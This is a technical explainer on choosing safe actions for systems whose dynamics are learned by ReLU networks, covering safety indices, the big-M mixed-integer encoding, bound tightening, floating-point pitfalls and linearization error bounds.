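# Choosing safe actions with mixed-integer programming when the dynamics model is a ReLU neural network

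## Background: keeping a learned system safe one step at a time

Safe control is the part of control theory about keeping a machine out of dangerous states, such as a car too close to the vehicle ahead or a robot arm too close to a person working next to it. Classical methods start from equations of motion written by an engineer. These equations are hard to obtain for many systems, so engineers train a neural network on recorded data to predict how the system will respond to a command. The controller must then use those predictions to choose safe actions. If the network consists of ReLU units, a common kind that turns an input z into max{0, z}, choosing a safe action can be written as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimization problem that existing solvers can solve exactly.

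Time runs in steps of length dt, the sampling time. At each step the controller reads the state x, a list of numbers that describes the system at that moment, and sets the action u, a list of numbers such as an acceleration and a turning rate. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, used a simulated vehicle with four state variables (two for position, one for speed, one for heading) and those two actions. Their dynamics network f takes the state and the action as inputs and predicts the rate at which the state changes, so the predicted next state is

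x′ = x + f(x, u)dt.

Linear inequalities limit the action u. For the vehicle, they are a lower and an upper bound on each of the action's two components. The controller has already measured x, so it only has to choose u.

### The safety index and the decrease condition

The user specifies which states are safe, and a safety index φ encodes this choice as a number φ(x) that is at most 0 when the state x is safe and positive otherwise. To keep a vehicle at least a distance d_min from an obstacle, one can use φ(x) = d_min − d(x), where d(x) is the current distance. To keep it between a lower distance d_l and an upper distance d_u behind another vehicle, one can use φ(x) = (d(x) − d_l)(d(x) − d_u), which is negative exactly when d(x) lies between the two.

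At every step the controller must choose an action that satisfies the decrease condition

φ(x′) ≤ max{0, φ(x) − γdt},

where γ is a positive constant, the required rate of return to safety. If the current state is safe, the right-hand side is 0 and the next state must be safe too. If φ(x) is positive and larger than γdt, the index has to fall by at least γdt. Closer to the boundary than that, the next step must bring the system back into the safe set.

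Applying the condition at every step limits how long a return to safety can take. After n steps the index is at most max{0, φ(x) − nγdt}, which is 0 once n reaches φ(x)/(γdt). The system is therefore safe again within that many steps, rounded up to a whole number. With φ(x) = 0.5, γ = 1 and dt = 0.1, it needs at most five steps. In clock time the bound is about φ(x)/γ, whatever the sampling time.

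A system that starts in the safe set and satisfies the condition at every step never leaves it. Control theorists call this property forward invariance, and the method is designed to guarantee it. The guarantee depends on three assumptions that the inequality does not ensure. First, every state the system can reach must have an allowed action that satisfies the condition, a property known as persistent feasibility. A car speeding toward a wall, for example, may still be at a safe distance but unable to stop in time. Second, the controller must find such an action before the step ends. Third, the real next state must match the predicted one, or differ from it by no more than the margin in φ allows.

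Much of the literature states the same idea with the opposite sign. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) count a state as safe when h(x) ≥ 0. Their h is a control barrier function if there is always an allowed action that keeps its rate of change above −α(h), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Setting h = −φ converts one notation to the other, but the two approaches restrict the action slightly differently. The discrete-time barrier condition in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026), rewritten for φ, is φ(x′) ≤ (1 − λ)φ(x), where λ is a fraction that the designer picks. With λ = 0.1 and a safe state at φ = −1, the barrier condition lets φ rise only to −0.9, while the decrease condition lets it rise to 0. From an unsafe state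 with φ = 1, the barrier condition limits φ to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. These bounds never reach 0, whereas the decrease condition with γdt = 0.1 forces a return to safety within ten steps.

*Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) shows the practical effects of this difference by comparing the continuous-time versions of both rules on simulated systems ranging from a ball to a robot arm with four degrees of freedom. The barrier rule intervened more often but more gently than the safe set algorithm, from which the decrease condition comes.

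### The easy case: dynamics affine in the action

Suppose an engineer does have equations, and that they have the form ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u. Such dynamics are affine in the action (the literature says "control-affine"): the state may enter in any way it likes, but u only through multiplication by a matrix. By the chain rule, the rate of change of φ is then

∇φ(x)·a(x) + ∇φ(x)·B(x)u.

Once the state is known, everything here except u is fixed. Requiring φ to fall at a given rate is therefore a single linear inequality c·u ≤ b, where the vector c is ∇φ(x)·B(x) and the number b collects the remaining terms. The actions that satisfy it form a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The safe action set is the part of this half-space that lies within the action limits. It is a convex polytope, so every action on the straight line between two safe actions is also safe.

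Correcting an unsafe proposal is now simple geometry. If the proposed action u_r violates the inequality and the corrected action stays within its limits, the nearest safe action is

u = u_r − ((c·u_r − b)/‖c‖²)c,

which moves u_r straight to the boundary and no further. When the action limits also bind, the controller has to solve a quadratic program, that is, minimize a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Solvers do this very quickly. Ames and colleagues cite quadratic-program controllers that ran at 200 to 1,000 decisions per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

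### What changes with a neural network

A ReLU network is in general not affine in the action, and a network with two units is enough to show the consequences. Let s be the distance to an obstacle straight ahead, which must be at least 1, so that φ = 1 − s. Let the action u be a steering command between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right), and suppose that swerving to either side increases the distance equally, as modeled by the dynamics network f(s, u) = max{0, u} + max{0, −u} = |u|. With s = 0.95, dt = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the index is 0.05 and the decrease condition requires the next distance, 0.95 + 0.1|u|, to be at least 1. The safe actions are those with |u| ≥ 0.5, which form two separate intervals, from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.

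So the safe action set consists of two separate pieces. Averaging a safe left turn and a safe right turn gives straight ahead, which is unsafe. If a policy proposes u = 0.1, the nearest safe action is 0.5, at a distance of 0.4. But a solver that starts at −0.8 and improves its answer by small moves will stop at −0.5, at a distance of 0.6, because every small move from there either increases the distance or leaves the safe set. Wei and Liu note a further difficulty for general nonlinear solvers, which use second derivatives to compute the next step. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives provide no useful information.

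In the example, only one of the two units is on when u is negative, and only the other is on when u is positive. On each side the network is affine, so the correction is trivial. A piece of the input space on which the network is affine in this way is called a linear region. Choosing the right region is hard because a network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10³⁰, even if most of them never occur. A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints and a linear or quadratic objective in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. With one such binary variable for each ReLU unit that could be either on or off, a solver can search over the patterns and the actions together and can prove that no better action exists.

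A curved safety index can make the optimization problem non-convex, with or without a network. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025), in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, point out that in discrete time this happens when the barrier function h is not concave. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) adds that it can happen even when the dynamics are linear. For example, if a robot must land outside a disc after each step, the permitted landing points surround the forbidden ones and so form a non-convex set. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) handles this by building the barrier function from affine pieces and using binary variables to select among them. MIND-SIS, from Wei and Liu (2021), instead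 replaces φ with a linear approximation around the current state.

Some methods avoid the mixed-integer program. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* uses models that are affine in the action, which it argues are needed to solve the discrete-time barrier condition efficiently. This restricts what the model can represent; no affine model can reproduce the swerving example, where left and right both help. *FAITH* (2026) trains a second network to imitate the filter's correction, so each decision takes little computation, but any guarantee from the filter then holds only up to learning errors. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for the boundary of the safe action set by querying the model at sampled actions. Their search can handle a disconnected set and does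 not need the network's weights, so it works equally well with a simulator. The mixed-integer program needs the weights, but it gives the best safe action according to the network, with a proof.

### Two objectives for the same constraints

The decrease condition usually allows many actions, so the controller needs an objective to choose among them. In tracking, a planner supplies a reference state x_ref for the next step, and the controller minimizes the distance ‖x′ − x_ref‖ between the predicted next state x′ and that reference. The objective is linear if distance is the sum of absolute differences, and quadratic if it is the squared Euclidean distance. Wei and Liu formulate their problem this way and describe it as model predictive control (choosing actions by optimizing a predicted future) with a horizon of one step.

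The other use is correcting a reinforcement-learning policy. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, and penalizing unsafe states makes the policy safe on average at best. A safety filter takes the policy's proposed action u_r and sends the machine the action u that minimizes ‖u − u_r‖² over the safe action set, so it changes the proposal as little as safety permits. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard design. If u_r is already safe, the filter returns it unchanged. The controller can check this by evaluating the network once, and has to solve the mixed-integer program only when the check fails.

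Filtering need not reduce performance much. Zhao and colleagues added their sampling-based safeguard to learning agents in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The agents had no safety violations during training and collected about 95% of the reward that leading safe-learning methods did. These results come from a different solver and one family of tasks, so they support using a filter more than they support any particular way of computing it.

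The choice of objective affects the controller's behavior but not the safety argument, which uses only the constraints. With affine dynamics, designers commonly work in two stages, first computing a reference action that ignores safety and then projecting it onto the set of safe actions. When the dynamics model is a neural network, the first stage is already hard, because there is no efficient way to invert the network to find the action that leads to a desired state. MIND-SIS therefore does both stages at once. Its results can differ from those of the two-stage method, because the safe action closest to the reference action is not always the one whose outcome is closest to the reference action's.

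### Where the method came from

The safety index goes back to 2014 work by Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka on robots that operate near people; Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* places it in Liu's doctoral research. They started from the user's measure of safety and added terms for how fast it changes, so a robot approaching a person quickly scores worse than one standing still at the same distance. Zhao and colleagues summarize the result as showing that a safe action then always exists if the equations are known and affine in the action and the action has no limits, but real motors and brakes do have limits.

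In 2016 Ames and colleagues combined barrier functions and performance goals in one quadratic program. Safety was a hard constraint, and the solver could relax the performance goal when the two conflicted. They tested the method in simulation on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The program could include limits on the action, but it still needed dynamics equations that were affine in the action.

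Researchers in automated planning had meanwhile begun to optimize over learned models. In *Nonlinear Hybrid Planning with Deep Net Learned Transition Models* (2017), Say, Wu and colleagues trained ReLU networks to predict the behaviour of water reservoirs, heated buildings and a robot on slippery ground. They translated each network into a mixed-integer linear program and planned 8 to 20 steps ahead. In the reservoir problem, their plans earned on average 15% more reward than a hand-written rule. Letting a reservoir run outside its desired range lowered the reward but was not forbidden. Speed was not the aim, and each problem had a time limit of one hour.

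The same year, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied a similar translation to network verification, which tries to prove that a trained network never fails on a given set of inputs. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, they checked whether any small change to an image could alter the label that a classifier assigns to it. They handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units, largely because they could show in advance that most units were always on or always off for the inputs in question. A safe controller can use the same constraints to describe the network, but it searches for an input that avoids a failure instead of one that causes it.

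Wei and Liu combined the encoding from this verification work with the safety index to create MIND-SIS, which they describe as the first method to derive safe control from a neural-network dynamics model. MIND is the mixed-integer program that the controller solves at every step, and SIS is a search, run beforehand, for a safety index that leaves a safe action available even when actions have limits. Hu, Lan and Liu (2024) judged exact mixed-integer programs too slow for most robots that have to react in real time. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* therefore drops the binary variables but keeps the tracking objective and the form of the decrease condition.

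## An exact encoding of the network with binary variables

A mixed-integer program allows only linear constraints. Each unit in a ReLU network first computes a = w·v + b, where v is the vector of the previous layer's outputs and training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. This equation is linear, so the program can include it unchanged. The unit then outputs z = max{0, a}. The maximum is not linear, and encoding it takes one binary variable and four linear inequalities.

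### One unit, four inequalities

Suppose that a always lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound h. (This h is a number and has nothing to do with the barrier function h(x).) These are the unit's pre-activation bounds. Let δ be a binary variable for the unit's status, 1 for on and 0 for off. The encoding is

z ≥ a,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ a − l(1 − δ),  z ≤ hδ,  δ ∈ {0, 1}.

If δ = 1, the constraint z ≤ a − l(1 − δ) becomes z ≤ a, which together with z ≥ a forces z = a. Because z ≥ 0, this is possible only when a ≥ 0. The remaining constraint, z ≤ h, rules out no further values.

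If δ = 0, the constraint z ≤ hδ becomes z ≤ 0. Since z ≥ 0 as well, z = 0, and z ≥ a then requires a ≤ 0. The constraint z ≤ a − l excludes nothing in this case, because a is never below l. When a = 0, δ can be 0 or 1, and z = 0 either way.

This is a big-M encoding, named after the letter traditionally used for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here, −l and h are those constants. MIND-SIS uses this encoding, and Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) still describe it in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* as the most popular way to put a ReLU network into an optimization problem.

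The bounds have to be valid. If a can reach 3 but the program uses h = 2, the constraint z ≤ hδ rules out every output between 2 and 3, along with the actions that produce those outputs. Bounds that are too wide, such as h = 200, leave the two cases unchanged in principle, but they slow the solver down and cause errors in computer arithmetic.

An encoding is exact if, for every allowed input, the constraints have a solution with the network's true output and no solution with any other output. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) states this geometrically. When the auxiliary variables, such as δ, are dropped from all points that satisfy the constraints, the remaining set must be the graph of the function. The two cases above prove this for one unit. The proof extends to the whole network layer by layer, because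 correct outputs from one layer give the next layer correct weighted sums and therefore correct outputs. If φ is linear, an action therefore satisfies the encoded constraints if and only if the network predicts that it satisfies the decrease condition.

### Bounds from interval arithmetic

To get l and h for every unit, Wei and Liu use interval arithmetic, which computes the range of a result from the ranges of its inputs. For example, if one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, their difference lies between 1 − 4 = −3 and 2 − 3 = −1. To bound a from below, they use the lower bound of each input vᵢ with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. They do the reverse to bound a from above. After the ReLU, the output lies between max{0, l} and max{0, h}, which gives the input range for the next layer.

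The calculation starts from the inputs of the dynamics network. The measured state enters as single numbers, so only the action has a range.

Take a network whose only variable input is an action u between −1 and 1, and whose first layer has two units with pre-activations u and −u. Both pre-activations range from −1 to 1, so both outputs, z₁ and z₂, range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic then gives the following ranges for some possible units in the second layer:

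| Pre-activation | Computed range | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ + 0.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | always on: output equals pre-activation |
| z₁ + z₂ − 2.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | always off: output is 0 |
| z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | on or off: needs a binary variable |
| z₁ + z₂ − 1.2 | −1.2 to 0.8 | on or off: needs a binary variable |

A neuron is stable if its bounds have the same sign and unstable if they have opposite signs. A single linear equation describes a stable neuron, so it needs no binary variable or inequalities. Only unstable neurons add cases for the solver to search. Whether a neuron is stable can depend on the current state, so a controller that recomputes the bounds at every step may need fewer binary variables than one that computes them once for all states.

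The binary variable for the last unit in the table is unnecessary. Since z₁ = max{0, u} and z₂ = max{0, −u}, their sum is |u|, which never exceeds 1. The pre-activation is therefore at most −0.2, so the unit is always off. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats z₁ and z₂ as independent and allows both to equal 1 at once, which no action can cause.

The output layer normally has no ReLU, as in the networks that Plate, Ganzer and colleagues describe, so it needs only linear equations. Wei and Liu's formulas, taken literally, apply the ReLU to the output layer too. Every predicted rate of change would then be zero or positive, so the network could never predict that a vehicle slows down.

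### A program small enough to solve by hand

Let the current state be x = 0, with safety index φ(x) = x and dt = 1, and let the dynamics network be

f = 0.5 − max{0, u} − max{0, −u},

with u between −1 and 1. If the controller does nothing, the state drifts to 0.5, which is unsafe. Pushing in either direction counteracts the drift. The policy proposes u = 0.2, which leads to x′ = 0.3, so the filter has to correct it. The current index is 0, so for any positive γ the right-hand side of the decrease condition is max{0, −γ} = 0, and the condition is simply x′ ≤ 0.

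Both units have pre-activation bounds −1 and 1, so both are unstable. The complete program is to minimize (u − 0.2)² subject to

- −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 (action limits)
- z₁ ≥ u, z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≤ u + (1 − δ₁), z₁ ≤ δ₁ (the unit that responds to positive u)
- z₂ ≥ −u, z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ −u + (1 − δ₂), z₂ ≤ δ₂ (the unit that responds to negative u)
- x′ = 0.5 − z₁ − z₂ (predicted next state)
- x′ ≤ 0 (decrease condition)
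- δ₁, δ₂ ∈ {0, 1}.

Two binary variables have four settings:

| δ₁ | δ₂ | What the unit constraints force | x′ | Safe actions | Closest to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | u = 0, z₁ = z₂ = 0 | 0.5 | none | – |
| 1 | 0 | u ≥ 0, z₁ = u, z₂ = 0 | 0.5 − u | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | u ≤ 0, z₁ = 0, z₂ = −u | 0.5 + u | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | u = 0, z₁ = z₂ = 0 | 0.5 | none | – |

The safe action set, |u| ≥ 0.5, has two separate pieces, as in the swerving example. Each piece corresponds to one setting of the binary variables, and fixing that setting leaves an ordinary quadratic program. The objective is 0.09 at u = 0.5 and 0.49 at u = −0.5, so the program returns u = 0.5. Because the comparison covers every setting, it proves that no safe action is closer to the proposal. For larger networks, solvers use branch and bound, a search that rules out most settings in groups.

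The returned action puts the next state at exactly x′ = 0, on the boundary of the safe set, as minimal corrections usually do.

### Why the coefficients grow with depth

Interval arithmetic ignores the dependencies between units at every layer, and the errors compound. Suppose each layer has 50 units, each unit has 25 incoming weights of 0.1 and 25 of −0.1, and the constants are zero. If the bounds on one layer's pre-activations are −h and h, its outputs lie between 0 and h. In the next layer, the positive weights contribute at most 25 × 0.1 × h = 2.5h and the negative weights at least −2.5h, so the bounds are 2.5 times as wide. After ten such layers, they are about 9,500 times as wide.

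A pre-activation reaches that upper bound only if every unit with a positive weight is at its maximum, every unit with a negative weight is at zero, and the same holds in all earlier layers. This does not happen in practice because the units share the same few inputs. The bounds can also shrink with depth. With weights of 0.03, for example, each layer would multiply them by 0.75.

In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) found the unfavorable pattern in a trained network with ten hidden layers, whose coefficients grew exponentially from layer to layer. They then computed better bounds by minimizing and maximizing each unit's pre-activation, subject to the constraints for the earlier layers. To reduce computation, this method lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns each problem into a linear program. The bounds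 are still valid because the linear program allows all the values the network can produce, along with some it can't.

This tightens the bound on the last unit in the earlier table. Summing the constraints z₁ ≤ u + (1 − δ₁) and z₁ ≤ δ₁ gives 2z₁ ≤ 1 + u, and the same step for the other unit gives 2z₂ ≤ 1 − u. Together they imply z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, so the pre-activation z₁ + z₂ − 1.2 is at most −0.2. The unit is therefore always inactive and needs no binary variable. In the ten-layer network of Plate and colleagues, the method cut the last layer's coefficients by a factor of about 100. Over all 1,080 networks they trained, it roughly halved the distance between the bounds. The bounds still widened with depth, but more slowly.

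### Tighter formulations that are still exact

Different sets of constraints can describe the same network exactly and still differ in how hard they are to solve. A solver starts by letting each δ take fractional values, which admits points that the network cannot produce. A formulation that admits fewer of these points is called tighter, and the solver can rule out cases sooner with it.

For a unit with one input, Anderson and colleagues show that the big-M encoding is already as tight as possible. Its weakness appears when a unit combines several inputs. They take a unit with two inputs between 0 and 1 and pre-activation v₁ + v₂ − 1.5, whose bounds are −1.5 and 0.5. At v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0 the pre-activation is −0.5 and the true output is 0. With δ = 0.5, however, the big-M constraints are

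z ≤ −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and z ≤ 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

so they allow an output of 0.25. The gap can be much larger. For a unit that adds up 50 inputs between −1 and 1, half of them at 1 and half at −1, the true output is 0 and the relaxed constraints allow 25. The big-M constraints depend only on the sum, and an input sitting at the edge of its range makes no difference to them.

One alternative to the big-M encoding gives each unit two copies of its inputs. One copy holds the input values when the unit is on, the other holds them when it is off, and constraints force the unused copy to zero. This is the tightest possible description of a single unit, but it makes the program much larger. By Anderson and colleagues' formulas, a network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units needs 2,906 continuous variables with this encoding, compared with 106 with big-M. Plate and colleagues note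 that Anderson and colleagues' own experiments found no significant performance gain from the larger encoding.

Anderson and colleagues therefore derived an equally tight description without copies. It uses one inequality for each subset of a unit's inputs. In the two-input example, the subset that contains only v₂ gives

z ≤ v₂ − 0.5δ.

The true network always satisfies this inequality. If the unit is off, z is 0 and v₂ is at least 0. If it is on, z = v₁ + v₂ − 1.5, which is at most v₂ − 0.5 because v₁ is at most 1. At v₂ = 0 and δ = 0.5, the inequality requires z ≤ −0.25, so it removes the false point. A unit with 50 inputs has 2⁵⁰ such inequalities, about 10¹⁵, which is far too many to write down. But finding the one that a given point violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so a solver can start from the big-M encoding and add inequalities as it needs them.

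In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) divide each unit's inputs into groups and treat the weighted sum over each group as a single input. One group gives the big-M encoding, one group per input gives the tightest description, and numbers in between give intermediate encodings. Grouping inputs with similar weights worked better than grouping at random. In tests on image classifiers, the solver finished 25% more problems within an hour with a few groups than with the big-M encoding, but performance declined at around seven groups because the program became too large.

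These problems had hundreds of inputs and took minutes to solve, so the numbers may not carry over to a controller with two action components. All of these formulations define the same safe action set, and in exact arithmetic they return equally good actions.

### What floating-point arithmetic does to exactness

The proof of exactness assumes that δ is 0 or 1 and that every inequality holds, but solvers guarantee neither. They compute in floating-point numbers, which store about 16 significant digits, and they accept a solution if each constraint holds up to a small feasibility tolerance and each binary variable is within a small integrality tolerance of 0 or 1. Even a small deviation can matter when it is multiplied by a large coefficient.

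The two-neuron program shows how. Replace its bounds of −1 and 1 by −10,000 and 10,000, which are valid but very loose, and suppose that the solver accepts a binary variable within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. It may then set δ₁ = 0.99999 and δ₂ = 0.00001. The constraints on the outputs become

z₁ ≤ u + 10,000 × 0.00001 = u + 0.1 and z₂ ≤ 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1.

At u = 0.3, the solver can choose z₁ = 0.4 and z₂ = 0.1, which gives x′ = 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0, so it would report u = 0.3 as safe. But the network predicts x′ = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is unsafe. The false solution is also closer to the proposal than the correct one, so it has a better objective value. With the original bounds, the same tolerance shifts the answer only from 0.5 to 0.49998.

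Feasibility tolerances cause a related error. If a unit's output is off by 10⁻⁶, the weights of all later layers multiply that error before it reaches the predicted state.

Wei and Liu's results suggest that such errors can stay tiny in small networks. They generated reference trajectories by running the dynamics network itself on random actions, so that perfect tracking was possible, and then used the mixed-integer program to track them. For networks with 100 to 200 ReLU units, the average tracking error was below 10⁻⁸. This average over ordinary inputs does not bound the worst-case error.

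Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built on the same kind of encoding, on ordinary networks trained to be robust. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that no small alteration would change its label. Then they used the verifier to find the alteration that came closest to changing the label and added tiny random changes to it. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an altered image within the permitted limits that the network labeled differently, although the verifier had proved that no such image existed.

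Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, provoked much larger errors with a purpose-built network. One of its units computes ω + 1 − ω for a very large weight ω. The answer should be 1, but for ω above 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵, the computer may lose the 1 to rounding and return 0. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every version of this simple network they tried, with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). They also hid the construction inside a digit classifier as a switch that changes the predicted digit. According to MIPVerify, small alterations could fool the classifier on 4.38% of test images, when the correct figure was 100%.

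Both papers attribute the errors to rounding, and neither isolates the effect of an integrality tolerance multiplied by a large coefficient. But they do show that a mathematically exact encoding can give false answers in practice. The huge weights that Zombori and colleagues used are unlikely to arise in a dynamics network trained on data. Jia and Rinard's setting is closer to safe control in one respect, because it involves inputs on the edge of a decision. They had to search for such inputs, whereas a safety filter lands on the edge almost every time it corrects an action.

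### Checking the answer and adding a margin

A controller can check its result more easily than a verifier can, because it needs only one safe action rather than a claim about infinitely many inputs. It can check the action by running the network forward and computing φ(x′), which gives 0.2 in the faulty example and reveals the error. The controller can then round δ₁ and δ₂ to 1 and 0, hold them fixed and solve the remaining quadratic program, which returns u = 0.5. Solving again with tighter bounds would also help.

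A small safety margin ε takes care of the errors that remain. The program then requires

φ(x′) ≤ max{0, φ(x) − γdt} − ε.

If numerical errors change the computed φ(x′) by at most ε, the network's true prediction satisfies the original decrease condition. In the example with bounds of −1 and 1, a margin of 0.0001 is more than enough, because the solver returns at least u = 0.50008 even with the worst rounding of the binary variables. With bounds of −10,000 and 10,000, the margin would have to be 0.2. A solver that made no error would then return u = 0.7 instead of 0.5, so it is better to tighten the bounds first.

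Jia and Rinard object that a margin chosen by intuition guarantees nothing, because the numerical error may be larger than expected, so a strict guarantee needs a proven bound on that error. They point to solvers that calculate with exact fractions and solvers that always round in the conservative direction, but as of 2020 both kinds were slow and nobody had applied them to network verification. A controller needs only a bound on the rounding error in a single forward pass of the network. This error is usually far smaller than the network's error in predicting the real system's behavior, which needs its own margin.

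Neither the check nor the margin helps when the solver reports that no safe action exists although one does. Zombori and colleagues' verifier failed in this way when it declared that a solvable set of constraints had no solution. A margin makes this outcome slightly more likely because it shrinks the set of safe actions. If the action limits in the example were −0.5 and 0.5, only those two values would be safe, and any positive margin would exclude both.

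## Turning the decrease condition into a linear constraint

The big-M encoding reproduces the network exactly, but the program also has to contain the decrease condition, φ(x′) ≤ max{0, φ(x) − γdt}. The right-hand side is a known number. On the left, φ applies to the unknown next state x′, and a mixed-integer program accepts that only if φ is linear. Useful safety indices rarely are. For collision avoidance, Wei and Liu use

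φ(x) = d_min^α₁ − d(x)^α₁ − α₂ḋ(x) + β,

where d(x) is the distance to the obstacle, ḋ(x) is the rate at which that distance changes, and α₁, α₂ and β are positive constants chosen in advance. The distance is the square root of a sum of squares, and for a fixed obstacle ḋ is the vehicle's speed times the cosine of an angle. Neither is linear in the state.

### A first-order approximation

MIND-SIS replaces φ by its first-order Taylor expansion, which follows the slope of φ at the current state:

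φ(x′) ≈ φ(x) + ∇φ(x)·f(x, u)dt.

Putting this into the decrease condition, subtracting φ(x) from both sides and dividing by dt gives

∇φ(x)·f(x, u) ≤ max{−φ(x)/dt, −γ}.

The gradient ∇φ(x) is now a fixed list of numbers, one per state variable, so the decrease condition is a single linear inequality on the network's outputs. It is still not linear in the action, because f is not, but the binary variables let us encode the network's ReLUs with linear constraints. With dt = 0.1, for example, the index can rise at a rate of up to 2 from a safe state at φ = −0.2.

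Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* that this kind of approximation turns a discrete-time barrier condition back into the ordinary continuous-time one. Like the continuous-time condition, it therefore works only if the action affects the first derivative of φ. With the simple index d_min − d(x), the left-hand side is −ḋ(x), which depends on the vehicle's current speed and heading but not on the acceleration the controller picks, so the inequality does not restrict the action. The index above includes ḋ because acceleration and steering change it immediately.

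### The complete program

At every step the controller measures x, computes φ(x), ∇φ(x) and the pre-activation bounds, and then minimizes ‖x′ − x_ref‖ subject to

- linear limits on u
- z₀ = (x, u) (network input)
- aᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for each hidden layer i (weighted sums)
- z = a for each unit that is always on, and z = 0 for each unit that is always off
- z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a − l(1 − δ), z ≤ hδ, δ ∈ {0, 1} for each unstable neuron
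- f = Wₙzₙ₋₁ + bₙ (network output)
- x′ = x + f dt (predicted next state)
- ∇φ(x)·f ≤ max{−φ(x)/dt, −γ} (linearized decrease condition).

The unknowns are u, x′, f, and all the a, z and δ. A safety filter minimizes ‖u − u_r‖² instead.

With several obstacles, Wei and Liu use a separate decrease condition for each. Using the largest of the individual indices as a single index φ would create kinks where two obstacles are equally critical, and φ has no single gradient there. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025) shows that in continuous time it is enough to impose the inequality for every gradient that occurs arbitrarily close to the kink and for the averages of those gradients. In discrete time, this can still miss a kink that lies slightly ahead, a problem that separate constraints avoid.

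### How large the neglected term can be

An example with one state variable illustrates the effect of the approximation. Let d be the distance to a vehicle ahead, which must stay between 1 and 3, and let the action determine the rate at which d changes, which can be between −4 and 4. A suitable index is φ(d) = ½(d − 1)(d − 3). Its slope is d − 2 and its second derivative is 1.

At d = 2.7 the index is −0.255 and the slope is 0.7. With dt = 0.1, the linear constraint lets the distance grow by 0.255/0.7 ≈ 0.364, to 3.064, which is outside the permitted range. The exact decrease condition would limit the distance to 3.

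The error comes from the curvature of φ. Here φ curves upward, so the linear approximation underestimates it. For a round obstacle and the plain index φ = d_min − d(x), where x is the position, φ curves downward or not at all. The linear approximation then never underestimates φ, and the linear constraint is at worst too strict. Velocity terms and upper limits on a distance can both produce errors in the unsafe direction.

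Wei and Liu bound the error using two constants. One is k, the Lipschitz constant of φ, which is the most that φ can change per unit of distance in the state space. The other is M, an upper bound on ‖f(x, u)‖ (unrelated to the M in "big-M"). The true change in φ over one step is at most kMdt, and so is the change that the linear formula predicts. The two can therefore differ by at most

ε = 2kMdt.

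This is correct but crude, because it allows for the true and predicted changes having opposite signs, although they nearly agree over short steps.

Hu and colleagues use the exact formula for the remainder in Taylor's theorem. It equals half the second derivative of φ in the direction of motion, evaluated somewhere between x and x′, times dt². If H bounds the size of the second derivative, the error is at most

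ε = ½M²Hdt².

In the example, the slope is at most 1 inside the permitted range, and the constants are k = 1, M = 4, H = 1 and dt = 0.1. The first bound is then 0.8 and the second is 0.08. The second bound is as tight as possible here, because a full-speed step of 0.4 produces an error of exactly ½ × 0.4² = 0.08.

The second bound is smaller when MHdt < 4k, which here means H < 10. It requires φ to be twice differentiable between x and x′, so it fails at kinks, where the first bound still holds. It also requires a deterministic model. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that with random noise in the dynamics, a typical step is proportional to √dt, so the remainder shrinks only in proportion to dt.

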